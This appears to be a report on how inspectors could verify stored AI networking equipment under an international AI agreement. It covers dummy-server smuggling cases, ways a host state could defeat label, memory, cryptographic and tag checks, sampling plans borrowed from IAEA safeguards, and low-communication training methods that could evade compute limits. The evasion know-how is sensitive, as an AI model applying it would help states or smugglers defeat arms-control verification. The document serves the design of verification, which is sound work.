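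### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the indictment. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought the servers, supposedly for its own use, and had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to keep the real servers, to deceive Super Micro's compliance staff.

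The compliance team counted 2,107 servers during an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, but prosecutors allege that the team was looking at dummies. That December, the group allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and "fixer", and another broker preparing for the visit. They used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, then put the dummies back into Super Micro's boxes.

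Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant. No trial has yet tested the detailed account of the dummies.

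If the account is accurate, counting machines and reading their labels failed to reveal a fraud involving thousands of large, expensive machines, although switching on a few of them would have exposed it. The auditors may also have contributed to the failure. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer to manage access during audits. Even a much better test would help little if the host could choose who runs it or which machines are tested.

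Dummy equipment is a problem for proposals that rely on counting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and that governments could begin this immediately. A count by independent inspectors is a reasonable start, but a host state could make more convincing dummies than a smuggling ring could.

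### Labels and serial numbers

A printed label with a serial number and barcode is the cheapest unique identifier. Assuming each scan takes five seconds (the handling times below are also assumptions), one person could scan a crate of 96 transceivers in 8 minutes. Scanning all 3.9 million transceivers in the example store would take one person about 5,500 hours, or just under three working years of 2,000 hours each.

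A successful scan proves only that the label carries a number on the list. Someone with a printer can copy the label, or may be able to move the original to a substitute using a hair dryer. Labels still help inspectors find the right record to compare with the item. If every site reports to one database, inspectors can also detect a copied label when the same number appears at two sites.

A false label can also make good equipment look like something else. EconoTimes describes a case in Houston in which a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings on goods with the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. A host could relabel switches as scrap or office equipment and send them out of the store, so inspectors need to check outgoing items as carefully as those that remain in storage.

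### Identity data in a transceiver's memory

A pluggable transceiver has a small memory chip that stores its maker's name, part number, serial number, wavelength and data rate, as Network Devices Inc.'s *How to identify counterfeit Cisco transceivers* explains. A switch reads this data when someone plugs the module in. An inspector could also read it and compare it with the label and the records. At 30 seconds per module, a crate of 96 would take 48 minutes. The comparison would catch a host that had copied the labels but not the memory data.

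A careful host would rewrite a substitute transceiver's memory, which is routine. Some switches accept only modules whose memory lists the right brand, so independent sellers write in the identity data that the customer's switch requires. In a 2016 discussion among network operators, *Programmable SFP+ Transcievers*, one contributor explained that this data usually sits in a simple memory chip. Some sellers protect it with a password, and some HP and 3Com modules ran a proprietary validation algorithm, which a copy would need its own small processor to pass. The blog post *Actually using “unsupported” SFP transceivers on HPE Aruba* prints the memory contents of a cheap module from the online marketplace AliExpress, which include HP's notice forbidding copying without permission.

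Tools for rewriting a transceiver's identity are easy to get. Reveltronics sells a programmer that the company says can change a module's manufacturer, model and serial number, correct the checksums and search for unknown passwords. It supports QSFP-DD and OSFP modules, two common types in modern data centres. A hobbyist has released a free tool, *I2csfp*, that edits the memory of older modules and tries to guess their passwords. The manual for FiberMall's programming box describes writing codes to one module after another in a batch. With such a box, copying the identities of a whole crate of modules might take an hour.

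Equipment that nobody has tampered with can also carry false data. In *Go-Fibereasy SFP module i2c/eeprom investgation (on Bpi-R4)*, a user examined three modules with sockets for copper cable and found that the data stored on all three listed a fibre connector. One still worked, at two speeds. Inspectors would therefore find some mismatches unrelated to cheating and would need to record them when the equipment arrived.

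### Signed challenges

A device is much harder to imitate if it holds a private cryptographic key. The maker stores the key in a protected part of a chip and signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the device's model and serial number. The inspector sends the device a new random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the certificate. Replaying an earlier answer would fail because the number changes each time. The standards body DMTF publishes a protocol for this exchange, the Security Protocol and Data Model.

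By 2026 some switches supported this method. Many Cisco models had for years contained a factory-installed key and certificate, which Cisco calls a Secure Unique Device Identifier. Chip makers can also give new processors a cryptographic identity by building in Caliptra, an open design from the industry group CHIPS Alliance, but they can't add it to existing chips. No public inventory appears to show how many switches in AI clusters have a key that an outside inspector could use. Transceivers are probably less likely to have one, since the trade in recoded modules suggests that many switches accept modules without a signature.

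A valid signature proves that it was made with the right key, but the key could be outside the device being tested. A dummy might forward the challenge by radio or through a network cable to the genuine switch in a secret cluster and return that switch's signature. To prevent this, inspectors could test the device in a shielded room with no connections except their own. They would also have to look inside some devices, because the host might move the security chip from a genuine switch to a cheap circuit board.

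The host might also extract the key. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem for a related proposal to have AI chips report their own location. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise want monitoring devices to protect their stored keys so that nobody can steal one and use it to make false claims.

If the host's own industry made the switches, the manufacturer could have kept a copy of every key. Inspectors could avoid relying on the manufacturer's certificates by issuing their own. A specification from the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, describes how to discover the identity keys in a device and issue certificates for them. Issuing certificates when the equipment enters the store would fix the list of accepted keys, but inspectors still could not tell whether copies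 of those keys existed. They would also have trouble ruling out a hidden function in the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip layout against its declared design among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Counterfeiters have already beaten related protections. In 2019 an IT company found that some of its Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches stopped working after a software update. The security company F-Secure took two of them apart, and *The Fake Cisco* (2020), its report, concluded that they were counterfeits. They looked and worked much like the originals and bypassed the checks in Cisco's start-up process. F-Secure found no backdoor, so the motive was probably money.

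In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for running a large trade in fake Cisco equipment. Prosecutors said that suppliers in China had altered older, cheaper devices, some of them discarded, to look like new and more expensive models, and had added components to get past Cisco's hardware authentication. A host could use the same methods to fill a pallet with convincing substitutes for switches.

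### Physical fingerprints and tags

Inspectors can also rely on random physical features that are hard to reproduce. The metal shell of a transceiver has fine scratches and machining marks, and inspectors could photograph a small patch at close range when the module arrives. The IAEA already identifies uranium cylinders by their surfaces. Transceivers would be harder to identify this way because there are millions of them, they come out of the same moulds and machines, and sliding one into a port may scratch it. There appears to be no published test of the method on transceivers.

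If the device's own surface is not distinctive enough, inspectors can apply a tag. Around the end of the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories developed one for missiles, made of clear resin containing small reflective mineral flakes. A reading device photographs the tag under light from several directions in turn, and different flakes shine in each picture. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of the flakes.

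Steve Fetter and Thomas Garwin explained in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989) that tags can also turn a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items. If a treaty allows 500 missiles, for example, inspectors could issue exactly 500 tags. A single untagged missile would then be evidence of a violation, so inspectors would not have to find and count every missile in the country.

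Tagging would suit the switches that a host keeps in use for inference. Inspectors would tag each permitted switch where it stands. Any untagged switch of a restricted type in a working data centre would then be a violation, whether it came from the store or from a secret factory. Inspectors could not use the tags to detect a switch in a building they never enter.

Arms-control treaties have used simpler identifiers. Under New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, each side marked its own missiles and bombers with alphanumeric codes. These codes were not meant to resist copying, and they were used alongside notifications and inspections. A realistic dummy of a strategic missile is also harder to make than a dummy transceiver.

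A chip can carry a fingerprint called a physically unclonable function, in which a circuit turns tiny manufacturing differences into a pattern that is different for each chip. Some versions use the values that memory cells take when the power comes on. Despite the name, Helfmeier and colleagues made a physical clone of one such memory-based fingerprint in 2013. The method also requires chips that let an inspector read the pattern, and parties could not count on equipment already in use having them.

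A surface fingerprint or a tag identifies only the part that carries it. A host could open a genuine transceiver, take out the laser and circuit board, and put cheap electronics into the original shell. The inspector would still find the right shell and tag. A tag across the seam would make this harder, because opening the shell would break the tag. Switches have fans and power supplies that technicians replace routinely, so the tag should go on the main circuit board or across the joints of the housing around it.

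### Testing whether the equipment works

A functional test of a transceiver needs a test instrument, a short optical fibre and a light meter, all of which the inspectors should bring themselves. It could go as follows:

1. The inspector cleans the optical connector, plugs the module into the instrument and reads its identity data.
2. The instrument asks the module for its status. Xena Networks' *Source code for xoa_driver.functions.cmis.cdb* shows commands that do this on a commercial test port.
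3. The inspector measures the brightness and wavelength of the light that comes out.
4. The inspector loops the fibre from the module's output back to its input. The instrument sends a known pattern of bits at the module's full rated speed and counts the errors in what returns.

Only the last two steps test the optics. The module responds to the instrument over a separate two-wire link, as the optical networking industry group OIF (2025) explains, so a cheap processor could send all the correct responses without any working optics.

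OIF's *Common Management Interface Specification (CMIS)* (2024) governs this link for newer modules. It includes diagnostics and measurements of bit errors, and since 2021 it has barred makers from putting standard features behind a password, so inspectors could use them without the maker's help. But these readings would come from the module itself, so inspectors should rely on the error count from their own instrument. The light measurement guards against a dummy that sends the bits straight back through its electronics without using any light.

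The error test is fast. A modern 400-gigabit link can work with about 2.4 errors per 10,000 bits, because the equipment at each end corrects them. At 4 × 10¹¹ bits per second, a module at that limit would produce about 96 million errors in a second, more than enough for a good measurement. Handling takes most of the time. If each module takes three minutes, a crate takes 4.8 hours and the whole store about 197,000 hours, or 98 working years. Instruments that test many modules in parallel would reduce this, but inspectors would still test only a sample. Some modules send and receive at different wavelengths, and for these the inspector needs a matching partner module instead of a loop.

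For a switch, the inspector would turn it on, check that it recognises all its ports and compare its firmware with the manufacturer's release. The firmware check is weak by itself. Petrie and Aarne note that secure boot, which lets a device run only software signed by the manufacturer, does not fully resist physical attacks, as the counterfeit Cisco switches showed.

A traffic test is more convincing. Engineers often connect a switch's ports in a chain with short cables, so that data from one generator passes through every port in turn. With 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, the switch would have to carry 51.2 terabits per second, far more than an old or small switch chip in a modern housing could handle. A dummy might have its ports permanently wired together in the expected order, so the inspector should choose the order at random on the day. Testing the 51,200 switches in the example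 store at half an hour each would take about 13 working years.

These tests measure what a device can do but don't identify the individual unit. In one respect, capability is what inspectors most need to know, because a host gains nothing by secretly replacing a stored transceiver with another that works equally well. It could have put the replacement in its secret cluster and left the store alone. Identity checks cost less to repeat, though, and they expose borrowed equipment. They also avoid repeated handling of the stored equipment and give the host fewer opportunities to accuse the inspectors of sabotage.

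### Weighing and X-raying closed crates

Inspectors may want to check crates without opening them, especially when the seals are intact. The fastest way is to weigh them. Suppose a crate holds 96 transceivers, each weighing 100 grams, and an empty shell weighs 60 grams. A crate of empty shells would then be 3.84 kilograms too light. A good scale would also reveal a single missing transceiver. However, a host could correct the weight with a few pieces of metal, so a normal weight proves very little. The crates should be metal for this check too, because cardboard and wood gain and lose moisture, which changes their weight.

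X-ray imaging is harder to defeat. It could show empty shells, missing circuit boards and lumps of ballast, and it might show that a module has fewer lasers or chips than it should. Inspectors could X-ray each crate when it is closed and compare later images with the first. But 96 metal shells in several layers would hide one another, so inspectors would need views from several angles or a layout that keeps the modules apart. A pallet of eight switches is thicker and has large metal heat sinks, so it would probably need a powerful cargo scanner, which shows less fine detail.

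An X-ray cannot show whether a laser still works or what data a memory chip contains. A crate of genuine transceivers that have failed in service would look almost the same as a crate of working ones.

### A crate of 96 substitutes

Suppose the host opens a crate in the example store and removes all 96 transceivers, worth about $115,000 at the $1,200 each that Wang and colleagues assume. The host replaces them with cheap, slower modules of the same outer shape. It moves the original labels to the substitutes, copies the memory data, adds a little metal to correct the weight, and closes the crate without leaving signs of tampering on the seal. Inspectors had tagged and tested the genuine modules on arrival. The times are for one inspector and exclude opening the crate.

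| Check | Assumed time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the modules | 2 minutes | Misses the swap |
| Scan all the labels | 8 minutes | Misses it, because the labels are the originals |
| Weigh the closed crate | 2 minutes | Misses it, because of the added metal |
| X-ray the closed crate | 10 minutes | Probably catches it, if the circuit boards look different and a reference image exists |
| Read all the memories | 48 minutes | Misses it, because the data is a copy |
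| Send each module a signed challenge | 48 minutes | Catches it, but only if the genuine modules had protected keys |
| Compare the tags on all the shells | 48 minutes | Catches it, unless the host has reused the shells |
| Measure errors at full speed on one module | 3 minutes | Catches it |

None of the checks that a commercial auditor would most likely use detects the substitution. The error test detects it after one module, because every module in the crate is a substitute. If the host had replaced only a few, the inspector would probably have to test more modules to find a substitute.

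A more patient host could put the cheap electronics inside the original shells. If the tags did not cross the seams, the tag check would also miss the swap, but the error test would still catch it. To pass the error test, the host would need modules that can carry data at full speed, which are what it wanted to steal. It might use worn-out modules that still pass a three-minute test but would fail repeatedly in a real cluster. To catch these, inspectors could run some modules for several hours at a high temperature.

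If the host had instead made the swap in the data centre, the inspectors would have tagged and recorded the substitutes, and every later identity check would confirm that the same worthless modules were still there. An X-ray would help only if the inspectors had a genuine module of that model from another source to compare it with. They therefore need to run functional tests on randomly chosen modules when the equipment arrives, and to apply the tags and close the crate before the equipment leaves their sight.

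## How much would have to go missing to matter, and how many crates must be checked?

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during processing. With this quantity defined, the IAEA can set its inspectors a specific target, such as a certain chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a year.

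Inspectors of stored networking equipment would need a similar number, the goal quantity, which is the smallest loss they design their checks to detect. If it is too large, a host could take a useful amount of equipment and stay below it, but if it is too small, inspectors would have to open thousands of crates at every visit.

Even the nuclear figures are disputed. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives lower estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, which put the plutonium in a 20-kiloton weapon at 3 to 6 kilograms, depending on the designer's skill. But there is a physical minimum, because too small a piece of plutonium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Computer networks have no such threshold, since a cluster of 1,000 accelerators is roughly half as useful as a cluster of 2,000. The goal quantity therefore depends on which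 training runs the parties want to prevent and how little equipment a host would need for one.

### Smaller and sparser networks

In the example store, a crate of transceivers corresponds to 16 accelerators and a pallet of switches to about 102. These ratios come from large three-tier networks, and a host building a secret cluster could choose a design that needs less networking equipment per accelerator.

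DeepSeek trained its V3 model on just over 2,000 GPUs. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* lists a two-tier network that connects 2,048 endpoints with 96 switches, which would fill 12 pallets. At the store's ratio, the same number of accelerators would need 20 pallets of switches. The difference is larger for transceivers. The two-tier network has 2,048 links between its tiers, so it would need only 4,096 transceivers, or about 43 crates, if the host used copper cables between the servers and the nearest switches. At the three-tier ratio, the same number of accelerators would need 128 crates.

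According to *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026), a two-tier network of 64-port switches can connect at most 2,048 endpoints. DeepSeek's design avoids this limit by running eight two-tier networks side by side, which could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs.

A host could also leave out some of the upper switches and accept slower communication between distant servers. *Rail-only* (2023) describes a network that omits the top layer of switches, costs 38 to 76 per cent less than a conventional one, and performs equally well for language models without mixture-of-experts layers. Those layers send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, often on different servers, so they need more connections. A host that wanted a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has such layers, might not be able to save as much.

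Wang and colleagues propose an even sparser layout that connects 65,536 network cards with 2,048 switches instead of the 5,120 in the example. It needs switches that can steer traffic around busy links, and the researchers had not yet tested its performance.

### Training with less communication

The host might instead change the training method so that the servers exchange less data. The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, often dozens or hundreds, without contacting the others. It then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and start another round.

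Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this in their four-GPU prototype in July 2026, training an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. This cut the traffic between the servers from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take more than nine days to carry the larger amount and about two and a quarter hours to carry the smaller.

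The two researchers still detected the DiLoCo run easily, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, far above inference traffic. But a monitor on a warehouse full of switches would not detect this traffic. The spikes are also avoidable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, explains that basic DiLoCo reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, and that a later version spreads the load by exchanging one part of the model at a time. Google's newest version also lets each group continue without waiting for the others, and its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

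Low-communication training has also worked outside the laboratory. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who earned rewards for contributing computing power. Each participant had at least eight modern GPUs and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. The software sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, rounded to two bits each, and carried the remainder over to the next round. This compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the model is well short of the frontier.

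Nobody has published a DiLoCo run much larger than this one, and estimates for larger runs rely on simulation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a developer who has up to two years and spreads the chips over many small sites. Each site has a connection of 100 megabits per second and the computing power of at most 16 H100 GPUs, the limit for unregistered clusters in MIRI's draft treaty. The table shows some of the results. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ of them.

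| Training run | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | 7 | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) | 625 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

The sites become much less efficient as their number grows, because copies of the model trained separately diverge. The larger models would also be worse than the table suggests, since each small site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. Rahman estimates that the 625-site run would produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

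These estimates extrapolate from experiments on at most 16 copies of a model to hundreds or thousands. Rahman considers the main conclusion robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimates also rest on some assumptions that favor the developer, such as an unlimited supply of good training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier.

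With a faster connection of 1 gigabit per second at each site, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 16 sites and $12.9 million. That speed is close to the 100 megabytes per second (0.8 gigabits) that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would leave in place after governments removed the fast cables. If Rahman is right, removing the switches would not by itself prevent a run of this size. It would make much larger runs slower and less efficient, and a theft from the store would undo that benefit.

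### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs even less communication than DiLoCo. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts takes most of the computing power and is inference, which the agreement would allow.

Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how a host could exploit this. The host would generate attempts on its declared servers, using perhaps 95 per cent of its computing power, and calculate the updates in a hidden data centre with the other 5 per cent. It would have to send the new model back to the declared servers regularly. Clymer assumes each rack is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, so a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take about eight hours to arrive. Developers normally update the model every few minutes,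 but Clymer cites evidence that long delays do little harm.

Clymer wrote the post after about a week of research and attached several caveats. Learning begins to suffer when developers discard more than about 15 of every 16 attempts, so a very tight limit on outgoing data might slow learning. Stricter checks, such as erasing the servers' memory every few minutes, would probably delay training with current methods by at least a year. Clymer later added that governments could probably develop such checks at short notice. He concludes that "we don't know" whether limits on communication would slow AI development in the long run.

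Newer research makes the updates easier to send. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that a reinforcement-learning update often leaves more than 99 per cent of a large model's parameters unchanged. By sending only the changed values, they cut the traffic by a factor of about 100 without losing information. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces the effect to small updates together with the limited precision with which computers store the parameters. At 100 megabytes per second, a full copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take 3.7 hours to send, but a hundredth of it would take just over two minutes.

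The hidden data centre in this scheme still needs a fast internal network, and the store is an obvious place to get one. In the example, 5 per cent of the accelerators is 32,768, and their network would fill 2,048 crates and 320 pallets. A smaller hidden cluster might also be enough, since it could use the attempts made by every declared server in the country. Reinforcement learning is therefore a reason to choose a small goal quantity. DiLoCo, however, makes small thefts matter less, because a host could do without the equipment.

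### How many crates to open

Inspectors would not need to open every crate to have a good chance of discovering a theft. Suppose the store has N crates, the host has filled D of them with substitutes, and the inspectors test n crates chosen at random. It is easiest to imagine that the inspectors have already chosen their sample and that the D falsified crates then take their places one by one. The first falls outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. For the next, one of the safe places is gone, so the probability is slightly lower, 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. If we ignore these small reductions, the chance β that every falsified crate escapes is

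β = (1 − n/N)^D

Solving for n gives the IAEA's basic formula for the size of a sample, rounded up to a whole number:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The formula leaves out the reductions, so it gives a slightly higher number of checks than necessary. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that the excess is never more than three items in any case that matters for safeguards.

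For the example store, N is 40,960. The next table uses a 5 per cent chance of missing the theft (β = 0.05). It also shows how much computing each theft would support, assuming that the accelerators are similar to H100s, perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and use 40 per cent of that capacity for useful work.

| Crates falsified (D) | Accelerators at the store's ratio | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match Llama 3.1-405B | Crates to check (n) |
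|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 11 hours | 17 days | 30 |
| 410 | 6,560 | 4 days | 5½ months | 299 |
| 41 | 656 | 6 weeks | 4½ years | 2,887 |

The sample is roughly three times N/D, so a goal quantity one tenth as large requires about ten times as many checks. Assuming that opening and resealing a crate takes half an hour and testing one transceiver takes three minutes, one inspector could check 30 crates in about two days, 299 in about a month, and 2,887 in most of a working year.

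The smallest theft in the table would let a host break the draft treaty's limit within six weeks. But in Rahman's model, the host could also break it within two years using two small sites and nothing from the store. A goal quantity of 41 crates would require a great deal of work from inspectors, and securing the store would still not be enough to protect the limit.

A goal of 410 crates is easier to justify. To train a model like Llama 3.1-405B over the internet, the developer in Rahman's scenario would need the equivalent of about 9,850 H100s and up to two years, and the model would be worse. With stolen networking equipment, 6,560 accelerators could train one in less than six months. The parties might want a margin in case the host builds a sparser network. If they assume two transceivers per accelerator instead of six, the same cluster would need only 137 crates, and inspectors would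 have to check 886.

The parties could also accept a greater risk of missing a theft. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the case. With 410 falsified crates, reaching these probabilities takes 23, 70 and 230 checks respectively. The lower probabilities may still deter a host that expects serious consequences if caught.

### What the formula assumes

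The calculation is only valid if the inspectors choose crates at random and can reach all of them. They should draw the crate numbers on the day of the inspection and keep the chosen crates in sight until they open them. If they always checked every fifth crate, or avoided those at the bottom of tall stacks, the host would put its substitutes where nobody looked, and checking more crates the same way would not help.

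The store's list must also be correct from the start. No sample can reveal equipment the host never delivered, and later identity checks would pass any dummies that the inspectors recorded as genuine.

Finally, the formula assumes that the inspectors' test detects every fake it is used on. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it, and the detection probability combines the two. If a test detected only half of the falsified crates it was used on, the inspectors would have to check 597 crates instead of 299 to detect the theft of 410. Checking more crates does not help if the test cannot detect a certain kind of fake. For example, a label scan would miss fakes with genuine labels even if the inspectors scanned the whole store.

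### When only part of a crate is fake

So far we have assumed that the host replaces everything in each crate it tampers with. The IAEA calls this a gross defect, meaning that all or most of the declared material in an item is missing. In a partial defect, a substantial fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Instead of taking 39,360 transceivers from 410 full crates, the host could take the same number by replacing half the contents of 820 crates or a single transceiver in each of 39,360 crates.

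Spreading the theft across more crates gives inspectors more falsified crates to find, but makes each one harder to recognise. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same problem for reactor fuel. In one example, a pond holds 2,500 fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. A state could obtain a significant quantity by taking four whole assemblies, or one pin from each of 384 assemblies.

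The inspectors have three instruments. The fastest takes about 3 seconds per assembly but detects only that a whole assembly is missing. Another takes a minute and detects when at least 30 per cent of the pins have gone. The slowest takes 7 minutes and can detect a single missing pin. A state could take 28 pins, just under 30 per cent, from each of 14 assemblies, so that only the slowest instrument could detect the theft. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a theft whichever strategy the state chose, the inspectors would need to check 172 assemblies with the fastest instrument, 543 with the middle one and 379 with the slowest. These checks would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also left out the possibility that the state puts convincing dummy pins in the gaps.

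A crate in the example store holds 96 transceivers. Suppose an X-ray of a closed crate reveals substitutes only if they make up at least 30 per cent of the contents. The host could then replace 28 transceivers in each of 1,406 crates, and the inspectors could X-ray the entire store without noticing.

Testing individual transceivers at full speed would prevent this. The host has replaced 39,360 of the store's 3,932,160 transceivers, or 1 per cent. Inspectors who pick a random crate and then a random transceiver inside it have a 1 per cent chance of picking a substitute, however the host has distributed them. Testing one transceiver from each of 300 crates therefore gives them about a 95 per cent chance of detecting the theft. Spreading the substitutes helps the host only if the inspectors rely on tests of whole crates.

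The inspectors could still use X-rays to reduce the number of crates they open. They might X-ray 299 closed crates to look for large substitutions, then open 89 others and test ten transceivers in each to look for smaller ones. If an X-ray takes ten minutes, this plan would take about 139 hours, compared with 165 for opening 300 crates and testing one transceiver in each. It would also disturb far fewer seals.

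All these plans assume that the host replaces the same number of transceivers in every crate it falsifies. A real host might vary the number from crate to crate. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* tested the IAEA's version of this assumption in simulations and found that the effectiveness of measurements for partial defects varied in complicated ways.

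### Switches and equipment of unequal value

Inspectors should sample switches separately from transceivers. A host that could make or buy transceivers elsewhere might steal only switches, and the store has far fewer pallets than crates. If the host falsified 64 of the 6,400 pallets, it would gain 512 switches, enough for about 6,550 accelerators at the store's ratio of switches to accelerators. By the formula, inspectors would need to sample 293 pallets to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting this.

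The inspectors would check 592 containers in total, including the 299 crates. If they instead drew 592 from a single list of crates and pallets, they would get only about 80 pallets, and their chance of finding a falsified pallet would drop to 55 per cent. Separate samples also work well against a host that steals a complete network. Each sample has a 5 per cent chance of missing its part of the theft, so the chance that both miss it is about 0.25 per cent.

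Similar reasoning applies to equipment of different speeds. The IAEA's formula treats all the items in a group as equal, even though they contain different amounts of nuclear material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines how the sample size and the detection probability change when a state takes as few items as possible. The differences could be large in the networking store, because one generation of transceivers may be several times as fast as the one before.

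Suppose a quarter of the crates hold transceivers that are four times as fast as the rest. The host could obtain the capacity of 410 ordinary crates by falsifying only 103 fast ones. To detect this with a single sample from the whole store, inspectors would have to check 1,175 crates. If they sampled the two types separately, they would have to check 294 fast crates and 224 ordinary ones, or 518 in total.

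### Theft in small steps

A host might choose protracted diversion, taking only a few crates at a time. Inspectors are less likely to detect a small theft in any single inspection, but if the host leaves substitutes behind, the evidence accumulates with each theft.

Suppose the host replaces the contents of 41 crates every year, and the inspectors test a new random sample of 299 crates each year. Their chance of having found at least one falsified crate is 26 per cent after the first inspection, 59 per cent after the second, 84 per cent after the third and 95 per cent after the fourth. By the fourth inspection, the host would have taken enough optics for about 2,600 accelerators. If it had taken the contents of all 410 crates at once, it would have faced a 95 per cent chance of discovery at the first inspection, but it would already have had enough optics for 6,560 accelerators.

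A patient host therefore gains less but has a fair chance of keeping a small cluster for a year or two. The inspectors would lose their advantage if they tested the same convenient crates every year, trusted intact seals and never looked inside, or treated each discrepancy as an isolated mistake. Finding one falsified crate in a sample of 299 suggests that the store holds about 137, although the true number could be much lower or higher. The IAEA draws an additional sample when it finds a defect, and a networking agreement could require the same.

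The parties must also decide whether the goal quantity applies to one year or to the whole life of the agreement. If inspectors reset the count of missing crates every year and accepted any shortage below 410, a host could take 400 crates each year and have almost a complete cluster of 65,536 accelerators after ten years. Carrying every unexplained loss forward would prevent this.

### Equipment borrowed for an inspection

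A country with several stores could show inspectors the same equipment at each one. Suppose it has emptied 410 crates at one store. Before the inspectors arrive, it brings in 410 full crates from another store, then returns them after the visit. The borrowed transceivers are genuine and pass every functional test. Each store appears complete on the day of its inspection, although the country is short of 39,360 transceivers.

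Inspectors can expose this borrowing by visiting both stores at the same time. The IAEA guards against borrowing between nuclear facilities with simultaneous inspections, held on the same day or within a short period. For networking equipment, the interval between visits has to be shorter than it takes to load the trucks, drive to the other site and unload.

Visiting many stores at once would take a large staff. At some fuel factories the IAEA instead inspects at random and at short notice. The operator regularly sends declarations to an electronic "mailbox", so its description of the inventory is already on record when the inspectors announce a visit. Under such a system, a host that wanted to borrow equipment would have to do so before it knew which store the inspectors would choose. The IAEA normally gives at least a day's notice of routine inspections at facilities with plutonium or more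 highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice elsewhere. A week would be long enough to move several hundred crates.

Visiting the stores simultaneously doesn't help if missing items are replaced with ones borrowed from an ordinary data centre or a secret site, so inspectors should also check the identity of every item they test.

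## What do cameras and other sensors add to seals?

A camera can reveal the theft of a whole crate even if its seal is intact, because it records who and what moved while the inspectors were absent. It also timestamps each movement, so inspectors can compare them with the host's records.

### How an IAEA camera works

The IAEA's standard surveillance equipment is the Next Generation Surveillance System. According to the IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*, each camera sits in a housing designed to show tampering and can run on batteries for long periods. A protected core holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret cryptographic keys, and an active mechanism detects attempts to break into it.

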